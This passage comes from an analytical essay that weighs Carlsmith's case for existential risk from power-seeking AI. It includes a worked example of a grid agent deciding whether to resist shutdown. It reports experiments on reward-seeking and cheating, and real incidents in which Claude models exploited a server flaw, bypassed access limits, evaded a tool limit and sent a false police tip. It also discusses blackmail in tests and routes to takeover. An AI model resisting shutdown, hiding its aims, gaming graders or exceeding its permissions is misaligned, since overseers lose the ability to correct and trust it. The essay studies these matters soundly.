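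There are several reasons to treat the doubling with care. The index measures tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look impressive by comparison. The acceleration is also hard for outsiders to see, because it is clear only when models that Anthropic has not released are included. And Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. METR does not take payment for such work, which makes it more credible than the company, but readers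 still have to take much of its judgement on trust.

Other evidence suggests that people still do much of the work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, its agents' completion rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI concluded that people were still central to the work. According to FutureSearch (2026), Google DeepMind's published documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

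The agents do worse at open-ended research than at set tasks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents took on questions that human researchers had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The newsletter, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and their colleagues, attributes much of the excitement to tests limited to narrow problems with verifiable answers.

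These findings are compatible with METR's. A company can double its pace by giving its researchers excellent assistants, even if the assistants fail half of the longer tasks and have poor judgement about what is worth studying. But under Carlsmith's definition, an APS system has to be able to take over a powerful kind of work almost entirely, not just assist with it. AI had not yet met that standard for AI research in late 2026, though it had come close enough, and was improving quickly enough, that a 65% chance of meeting it by 2070 now looks much too low.

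### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this way of reasoning from trends misunderstands intelligence. He explained why in *Quillette* in September 2026, in an open letter to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a debate. Pinker's first argument, which Alexander quotes in an open reply, is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that what it can know depends on observation and experiment. He says the people predicting doom instead imagine intelligence as an amount of power, and draw a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and on to a superintelligence that knows everything.

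Alexander answers that nobody needs a theory of intelligence to see that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He compares Pinker's reasoning to a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proved" that machines could never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. Words like "bigger" and "smarter" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones. A snake is longer than a person but not as tall, and there is no fact about which is bigger, but a cruise ship is bigger than both.

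Alexander also cites statistical evidence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering. He grants that current models are better than people at some things and worse at others, but argues that if the models keep improving, they should eventually overtake people even in the models' weakest areas.

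Alexander's past predictions have been more accurate than Pinker's. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that language models could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to get past such failures and Pinker did not. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem, and an OpenAI model has since solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker has conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*.

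Neither the cruise ship nor the correlations refute Pinker's point about knowledge. A model that scores very well on every existing test still cannot deduce how a new drug will affect the liver; someone has to try the drug. The correlations describe existing models on tests that people knew how to write, so they do not show how quickly a very clever system could learn things that nobody knows yet. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, and claims only that there is no good reason to think it will do so just below the human level.

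Carlsmith's premise requires only that AI beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, which is less than either man is arguing about. It doesn't assume that intelligence is a single quantity or that an AI would know everything. Even if Pinker is right that every mind is good at some problems and bad at others, an AI system might still be extraordinarily good at hacking and engineering but bad at comedy. His argument is a stronger objection to the idea of a machine that can outthink people about anything.

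### Whether improvement would run away

Many forecasts of superintelligence assume that recursive self-improvement will get faster with each generation of AI, an idea sometimes called the singularity hypothesis. Critics reply that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and that the slowest step in a process limits how fast the whole process can go.

A simple model illustrates the disagreement. Suppose an advance in AI is worth 1 unit, and using the improved AI for research brings a further gain of r units, which in turn brings r², and so on. The gains shrink and add up to 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1, but the total has no limit if r is 1 or more. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam estimates from current data that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple model, which is cruder than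 his, that would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add between 11% and 25% to each advance. Naam still expects very rapid progress and says he may prove to be another forecaster who underestimated AI.

The doubling METR measured does not refute Naam. METR measured how fast one company is improving its models, while Naam is asking how much each improvement speeds up the next. A pace that doubled and then held steady would be consistent with both METR's measurement and Naam's view. METR also looked for obstacles and found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, though its view had changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in the result.

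Forecasters have also quickly changed how they treat these obstacles. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, pushed its central dates back by about four years. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) explains that the group's new model allowed for shortages of electricity and chips and for delays in building data centres. The model put nearly autonomous software development in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. Zvi writes that METR's findings, which he reads as several months ahead of the original scenario, moved many people towards earlier dates, and the AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026.

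The first premise does not depend on who is right about this. Carlsmith avoided assuming a sudden explosion, and steady improvement over 20 years would satisfy his premise just as well as a leap in 2027. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, is undecided about the explosion but still expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects before long. Speed matters more for the later premises, because slow progress gives people time to notice and correct failures.

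### From capability to power

A system can be better than any human at a task and still have no power over anyone. A model gains no power by proving a theorem, but the same model would have much more power if it had a bank account and access to a power company's computers. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do in a test from its ability to change the world, which depends on where people put it and what they allow it to do. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, much as electricity and other past technologies did.

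Carlsmith concedes that a single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, since people owe most of their dominance to accumulated knowledge, technology and organisation. He also concedes that tasks that bring power today may bring much less once society has adapted. Hacking, for example, brings little power against systems that other AI has made secure. And he expects some routes to power to be slow, because new technology often requires laboratories, workers and physical experiments.

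Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, bases the same doubt on diminishing returns to intelligence. If being smarter helps less and less beyond a certain point, a superhuman planner could still lose to people with more money, weapons or territory.

A company is restrained by the people in it, who share ordinary human limits and mostly ordinary human values, and who can refuse orders or resign. A group of AI systems might have none of these restraints. The sceptics' case therefore gets less support than it first seems to from the fact that no company has taken over the world, even though a large one can do far more than any individual. AI systems could also begin to gain power without robots or a secret weapon. Carlsmith points out that an AI system could pay people to work for it, persuade them, or threaten them, and that much of its influence might come from peaceful means such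 as selling things people want.

The distinction between capability and power is therefore a weak objection to the first premise, which claims only that people could build a system able to do such work. It is a stronger objection to the fifth. An electricity company that keeps its AI system away from the controls reduces the danger without making the system less intelligent. The protection depends on how far companies and governments limit the access they give AI systems. Commercial pressure discourages such limits, because an agent with more access can do more useful work.

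## Whether powerful AI would act against people and escape correction

An AI system that could outmanoeuvre everyone would still be no danger if it reliably did what people wanted. Carlsmith's third premise, to which he gave 40%, is that this reliability would be hard to build in. His fourth, to which he gave 65%, is that some systems in use would therefore seek power nobody meant them to have. The reasoning behind both premises predates ChatGPT and combines two claims about goals with one about training.

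### Goals, and the trouble with training them in

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom's examples of final goals were counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is true, a very intelligent machine could be unkind, but the thesis gives no reason to think this is likely.

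Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would have the same intermediate goals. Commonly cited examples are staying in operation, gaining resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's goals unchanged. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", and so has a reason to stay in operation even if nobody programmed a survival instinct into it.

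Some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open. Suppose a machine can either accept shutdown or go on to one of three other final states, and its goal is picked at random, so that it is equally likely to prefer any of the four. A perfect planner then avoids shutdown three times out of four. With 99 other states instead of three, it avoids shutdown 99 times out of 100. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that such theorems do not establish that AI would disempower humanity. Unlike the machine in the example, real AI systems are not given goals at random and do not plan perfectly. Avoiding shutdown is also very different from taking power away from people.

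The claim about training is that developers cannot reliably give a system the aim they intend, because a model can produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. More recently, the start-up Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time (Booth, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*). Goodfire reduced the cheating by also penalising signs of it inside the model, but so far only in models about 1/300th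 the size of the leading ones.

### From an assigned goal to resisting shutdown

Suppose an electricity company trains an AI agent to keep blackouts rare and puts it in charge of the grid. A year later, the managers decide to switch it off and install a different system. The agent will resist only if all of the following assumptions hold.

1. Training has given the agent a lasting aim, and that aim is to have few blackouts rather than to do what the managers want.
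2. The aim covers next year's blackouts as well as today's.
3. The agent understands its situation well enough to foresee the shutdown and its effects.
4. It expects more blackouts without it, say 150 next year under the new system against 100 if it stays.
5. Nothing else it aims at, such as obeying the managers, outweighs that difference.
6. It has some means of resisting, such as copying itself to another computer, with a good enough chance of success.

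How good a chance depends on what happens if it fails. Say the managers would then rip out much of the automation, which would lead to 170 blackouts. If resistance succeeds with probability p, the expected number is

100p + 170(1 − p) = 170 − 70p,

which is below 150 only if p is greater than 2/7, or about 29%.

The agent needs no malice or fear of death to make this calculation. The calculation also explains why good behaviour can be weak evidence of an agent's aims. If its chance of resisting successfully is 20%, the agent lets the managers switch it off, just as an obedient one would. If it becomes more capable and the chance rises to 40%, it resists, although its aim has not changed. In a more deliberate version, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", an AI hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them.

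Changing the fifth assumption could avoid this result. If training had also made the agent treat disobedience as equivalent to 60 extra blackouts, it would count resisting as equivalent to 160 blackouts even if it were certain to succeed, and it would accept the shutdown. Developers try to train in a similar aversion to disobedience, but they cannot yet check directly that it is there, or that it would hold in situations the training did not cover.

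### Whether a superintelligence would think better of it

The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its supporters predict that a superintelligence would escape control, they mean a greater degree of the general intelligence that humans have, but when they argue that intelligence is compatible with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. General intelligence lets people step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose so that both enjoy the game. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't also question whether its task is worth doing.

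Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. On the standard account, it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet the account requires that it never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts. Müller and Cannon consider this limit on its thinking arbitrary. A program that knows only the Go board threatens nobody, because it has none of these thoughts. They argue that a program able to think about the wider world should also be able to think about ethics. They accept that a badly designed system with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage.

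Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent paperclip maker could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for comparing the two would be the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. It could understand that killing everyone violates the Ten Commandments and not care. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, the machine would change its goal because that would lead to more paperclips.

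He concedes that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled an agent to act on them. These claims are disputed, and he doubts the combination. He also points out that people might not be safe even if all three were true. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine that followed it might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

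Häggström is right that understanding a moral claim is different from being moved by it, and this is enough to answer the charge that the argument is incoherent. But part of his defence is true by definition. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine could not realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine that did so never had the final goal of maximising paperclips. He admits that this is somewhat circular. His answer leaves open whether the systems that companies train have final goals in his sense, and he is not sure that even people do.

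### Pinker on the drive to dominate

Pinker's best-known objection is that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that humans have both because natural selection, a competitive process, produced them, and that engineers who build an intelligent machine need not give it ambition.

Pinker's reassurance rests on a claim very close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to warn people about AI. It is a good answer to films in which machines rebel out of resentment, but not to the example of the electricity grid, where the agent has no goal of ruling anyone and resists its managers only because it predicts more blackouts if they switch it off. Pinker could still deny that a machine without human drives would have any lasting aim to protect, which would challenge the first assumption. But his contrast between evolution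 and engineering is weaker for systems that nobody designs in detail. Training adjusts billions of numbers according to results, and in this respect it is more like breeding an animal than drawing a blueprint.

### How coherent, and how far from ours

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) raises several objections to the same assumption. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, observes that the danger is clearest for a system that always does whatever best serves a single measure of success, because such a system has a reason to take control of anything that might help. No physical system can do all the calculation this would require, so real systems pursue their goals imperfectly, some more consistently than others. Grace calls them "pseudo-agents". They range from a thermostat to a machine that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research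 and building a mining empire.

She thinks many useful systems could stay well short of that extreme. A household robot could tidy a house reliably using a huge number of fixed responses to particular situations, without ever looking for a new way to make it tidier. Buyers also have reasons to avoid very single-minded machines, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. And many goals are short-term. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time raising money to improve their chess.

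Grace also questions whether an AI system's values would be far enough from ours to be disastrous. People's values differ, so a future shaped by a slightly misaligned AI might be no worse than one shaped by other people. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future in which the same perfect moment repeats forever. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but AI systems that learn from many photographs almost never do. If an AI learned human values as well as it learns faces, its errors might be small. She makes an exception for a system that understands it is in training and fakes the values its developers want, because its real values could then be almost anything.

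One of Grace's sketches of a safe future looks less plausible now that companies compete to sell agents. In it, buyers mostly want systems that turn inputs into outputs, like the language models of 2022, and want few that try to bring about results in the world. But her main point is still sound. Nobody knows how strong the pressures towards coherent, far-reaching goals are, or how much coherence a disaster would require. This uncertainty makes Carlsmith's 40% hard to defend as a precise number, but it gives no reason to put the probability near zero.

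### What experiments show about training

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested what models learn to aim for. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards finished tasks, an automatic grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to get a high score from the grader will behave the same as one that aims to do what the developers intend, so the experimenters had to find a way to tell the two apart.

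Researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a training run that taught skills but included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished no matter what. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

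A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training continued. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They then tested the models on a choice of coding style, and the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

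This is good evidence that training can give a model an aim its developers did not choose, but it comes from coding tasks and unfinished versions of one model. The experiment also does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding modification. Only the second is close to the agent in the shutdown example. The 9% figure is partly reassuring, since the same model usually kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The remaining worry is how it would behave with no grader present, or with one it could fool.

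There is also a theoretical reason to expect this tendency to grow. Suppose training covers 1,000 kinds of task equally. A trick that works on only one kind earns reward in a thousandth of the training, but working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all of it. *Physics of RL* finds, using a simple mathematical model, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. But trying to do what the developers intend can also earn reward on many kinds of task. Which of the two becomes dominant should depend on how often graders reward something the developers did not want.

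Experiments have given different results on how far bad behaviour learned in one task spreads to others. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on Alexander's blog, contrasts two of them. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code, and it became broadly immoral, even naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated freely on graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless a prompt told it that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

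Good habits can spread too. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being to a model's usual training, and the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. These models look more like Grace's pseudo-agents than Bostrom's paperclip maker, since none of them clearly pursues one goal in every situation. But Qi and colleagues' model would have passed a safety test with no mention of grading.

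Direct evidence of self-preservation is harder to interpret than it first seemed. In earlier tests by Anthropic, leading models took harmful actions, including blackmail, in fictional workplace scenarios. Instrumental convergence would predict something like this from an agent facing replacement. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now believes the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and says newer models no longer do it. If that is right, the models were imitating a familiar character rather than working out that they needed to survive. An AI that resists shutdown for that reason could still be dangerous, but changing its training may be enough to stop the behaviour.

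### Failures outside the laboratory

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude had also gained access to outside systems during security tests, and in September Anthropic identified two recurring faults in its behaviour. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

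Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes further cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the incidents it had reported before.

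Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives details of three incidents. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run the calculation there. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Haiku 4.5 also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Judging from the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

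The cases therefore have different causes. The repeated submissions look like an ordinary mistake. The break-in at the university is closer to what the argument for existential risk predicts, since the agent met an obstacle and removed it in a way nobody had authorised. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence where the model should have stopped. The behaviour supports the claim that capable agents find unintended routes to a goal, and shows that the developer's restrictions did not reliably hold.

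It is much weaker evidence of lasting hostile aims. None of Anthropic's four categories involves resisting correction or pursuing an aim after the task was over. Booth writes that the models in that year's incidents were trying to maximise test scores and were "not in pursuit of world domination". That claim about their motives may be too confident. iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its own explanations. An agent might well have used the same flaw in the university's server whether or not it had an aim beyond the current task.

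### Chances to stop

Even if some AI systems would resist correction given the chance, people might still stop them in time. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this reply as the "checkpoints" argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. On this argument, people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at each point. Pinker gives a short version: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one."

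Blake Richards and three co-authors made a fuller case in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, arguing that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, and would presumably realise this. It would then want to preserve humanity, because people would be as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and they argued that people would have many opportunities to reconsider before creating one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was himself warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly from misuse.

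Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in any checkpoint that comes after superintelligence exists. Such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence, so it applies less to a system that is superhuman at only a few things. The grid agent might be excellent at managing electricity but bad at hiding, in which case Schmidt's answer could be adequate.

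Richards's dependence argument is a good reason to doubt that a newly built superintelligence would kill everyone at once, but a poor reason to think people would stay in charge. Although we depend on plants, we decide which ones grow and where, and we clear forests when it suits us. An AI that needed human workers could pay, deceive or threaten them while it acquired the means to replace them. Companies also have commercial reasons to automate power stations and factories, whether or not anyone sees this as a decision about humanity's future.

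The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, as Swoboda and colleagues agree. To use it, people must recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and all refrain from building it.

The danger is hard to recognise, partly because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and partly because models may behave differently when they detect a test. Højmark and colleagues found that some models, when told that the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, treated the conflict as a trap and sided with the user for that reason. People can also be slow to notice what has already happened. Anthropic discovered Claude's false murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The tip was a single trivial message that the police had marked as spam, so the delay does not prove that a larger effort would escape notice. But an AI trying to avoid shutdown would have a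 reason to hide what it was doing, which Claude apparently did not.

The advice not to build a dangerous AI system is harder for everyone to follow when companies are competing. If five companies could build one, and each independently had an 80% chance of holding back, the chance of all five holding back would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A company that stops alone loses customers and barely reduces the danger if its rivals carry on, so each may continue even if all of them would prefer that everyone stop. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023, when the profits at stake were still limited.

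But the five companies' decisions need not be independent. A government can bind all the companies in its territory at once, and an agreement between governments could bind more. Companies and officials do sometimes act on warnings, as they did in October 2026. Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. US officials said they would now require AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents and to fix the problems, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Both measures are much easier for a company to accept than giving up a more capable model while its rivals build theirs, so they are only weak evidence that anyone would use the checkpoint Pinker has in mind.

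## From great harm to an existential outcome

Carlsmith's fourth premise requires that AI systems seeking power do a trillion dollars of damage. Even if nobody stops in time and this happens, the loss would be less than 1% of the world's annual economic output, which is more than $100 trillion. An existential catastrophe would be far worse, and public arguments about AI usually don't explain how the damage would become that severe. Someone can show convincingly that AI will help cause a disaster without giving any reason to think humanity would never recover.

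### What a cyberattack would have to do

Cyberattacks illustrate the problem well because the evidence of danger is recent and strong. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated, well-protected company network without human help in every run they completed (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

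For this ability to lead to an existential catastrophe, the models would first have to succeed against real organisations that were defending themselves. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute's caution that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace any security team on watch.

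The attack would then have to disable the systems that keep people alive, such as electricity, water and food distribution, in most of the world at about the same time, and they would have to stay down for longer than people could manage with reserves and emergency repairs. This would be harder because countries use different equipment and defenders have AI too.

Even if the attack did all this and killed a billion people, it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild, or if someone used the chaos to take permanent control of them. A test of network security provides no evidence that either would happen.

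Cyberattacks therefore matter more to the existential argument as a way for an AI system to do something else, such as escape to other computers or steal money. The argument then depends on what the system could do next.

Thorstad, the critic of the power-seeking theorems, thinks writers on existential risk have often passed over such gaps. His blog series *Exaggerating the risks* examines leading estimates that he considers too high, including those for climate change, biological weapons and Carlsmith's power-seeking AI. He argues that some are orders of magnitude too high and have very little evidence behind them. The thirteenth part opens with Ord's worry that, as biotechnology spreads, thousands or millions of times more people will be able to misuse it, and that they might include someone misanthropic enough to "try to cause … worldwide catastrophe".

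Ord's reasoning correctly shows that an attempt would become much more likely, but it doesn't establish whether one could kill everyone. If one person in 100 million has such motives, and the number of people with the necessary skills grows from 10,000 to 10 million, the expected number with both rises from 0.0001 to 0.1.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tried to answer that question for AI. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.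 They did not count the collapse of civilisation, because some people would survive it.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, considers three routes to extinction. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects that some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, and might be able to rebuild.

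The team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would therefore also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves, after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

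The third route was geoengineering, which is deliberate, large-scale interference with the climate. The team concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that remained habitable. But industry can also make gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" that might refute the team's hypothesis. The report adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

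According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the objective of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it without exposing it, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had all four, perhaps by accident.

The study gives some support to both sides. It shows how hard it would be for even a very deadly pathogen to kill everyone. But the team began with a sceptical hypothesis and could not confirm it, and Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all. The team also acknowledges that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

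The requirement of intent is only partly reassuring, because an AI might aim at extinction without hating people, if it expected them to interfere with some other goal. People have also driven many species to extinction without meaning to, by taking over the land those species lived on, and an AI-run economy that took over enough of the Earth's land and energy could do the same to us. RAND's three routes are all ways of attacking people, so the study did not examine this possibility.

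### The reply that an AI could take its time

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to reduce existential risks, objected that the RAND team had no reason to limit a future AI to three methods, because people cannot list everything a much cleverer mind might think of. The objection is a fair warning against treating the study as proof of safety, but it does not help show that there is a danger, since anyone could say the same about any unknown method.

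The Observatory's main argument is that taking power requires far less killing than extinction does. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. An AI that took control in a comparable way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

This removes most of the obstacles RAND identified. An AI in control would not have to hide or hurry, and before harming anyone it could have people build the robots that would replace them. Isolated communities would be no safer than others if the AI could search for them for centuries.

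But the reply assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the hardest part to establish. The figure of 0.01% also makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded the country and threatened to bomb more cities, and an AI would need some equivalent of that army. The occupation ended after five years, when the Allies defeated Germany. A country can lose control of its affairs completely and regain it, especially with outside help, but there would be nobody outside to help if an AI controlled the whole world.

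### Disempowerment without mass death

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and his sixth and last is that this is an existential catastrophe. Both could be true even if everyone survived. His 95% for the sixth premise assumes that the fifth is true, so it is his probability that a permanent loss of power is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them, and does not assume that people should always keep power.

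His 40% for the fifth premise therefore has to be the probability that AI systems take control and people never regain it. If the chance of a takeover were 60%, for example, the chance that it would be permanent would have to be about 67% to give his figure. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely but would not last should give this premise a low probability.

AI systems would also need a reason to take so much power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that one must show both that AI agents would find power useful for many of their goals and that they would care so little about the consequences of seeking it that they would accept humanity's complete disempowerment. The agent that runs the electricity grid could protect its position by disabling one off switch, and would gain little from controlling farms or parliaments. Carlsmith partly avoids this objection because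 he requires only that the power-seeking of many systems add up to full disempowerment. If thousands of agents each made themselves impossible to remove, people could lose control of most of their institutions even though no single agent wanted to rule the world.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. To cause one, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The December cyber test is evidence of rapid progress in gaining access, but it provides much less evidence about the other abilities.

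### What would make the loss irreversible

Carlsmith expects a takeover to be hard to undo mainly because AI systems would resist. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to stop anyone from cleaning it up. AI systems seeking power would work against every attempt to remove them, perhaps more skillfully than the people trying to do it.

This explains why recovery would be hard, but permanence requires more than that. Suppose people had only a 1% chance of regaining control in any given century. The chance of their failing for 100 centuries in a row would be

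0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

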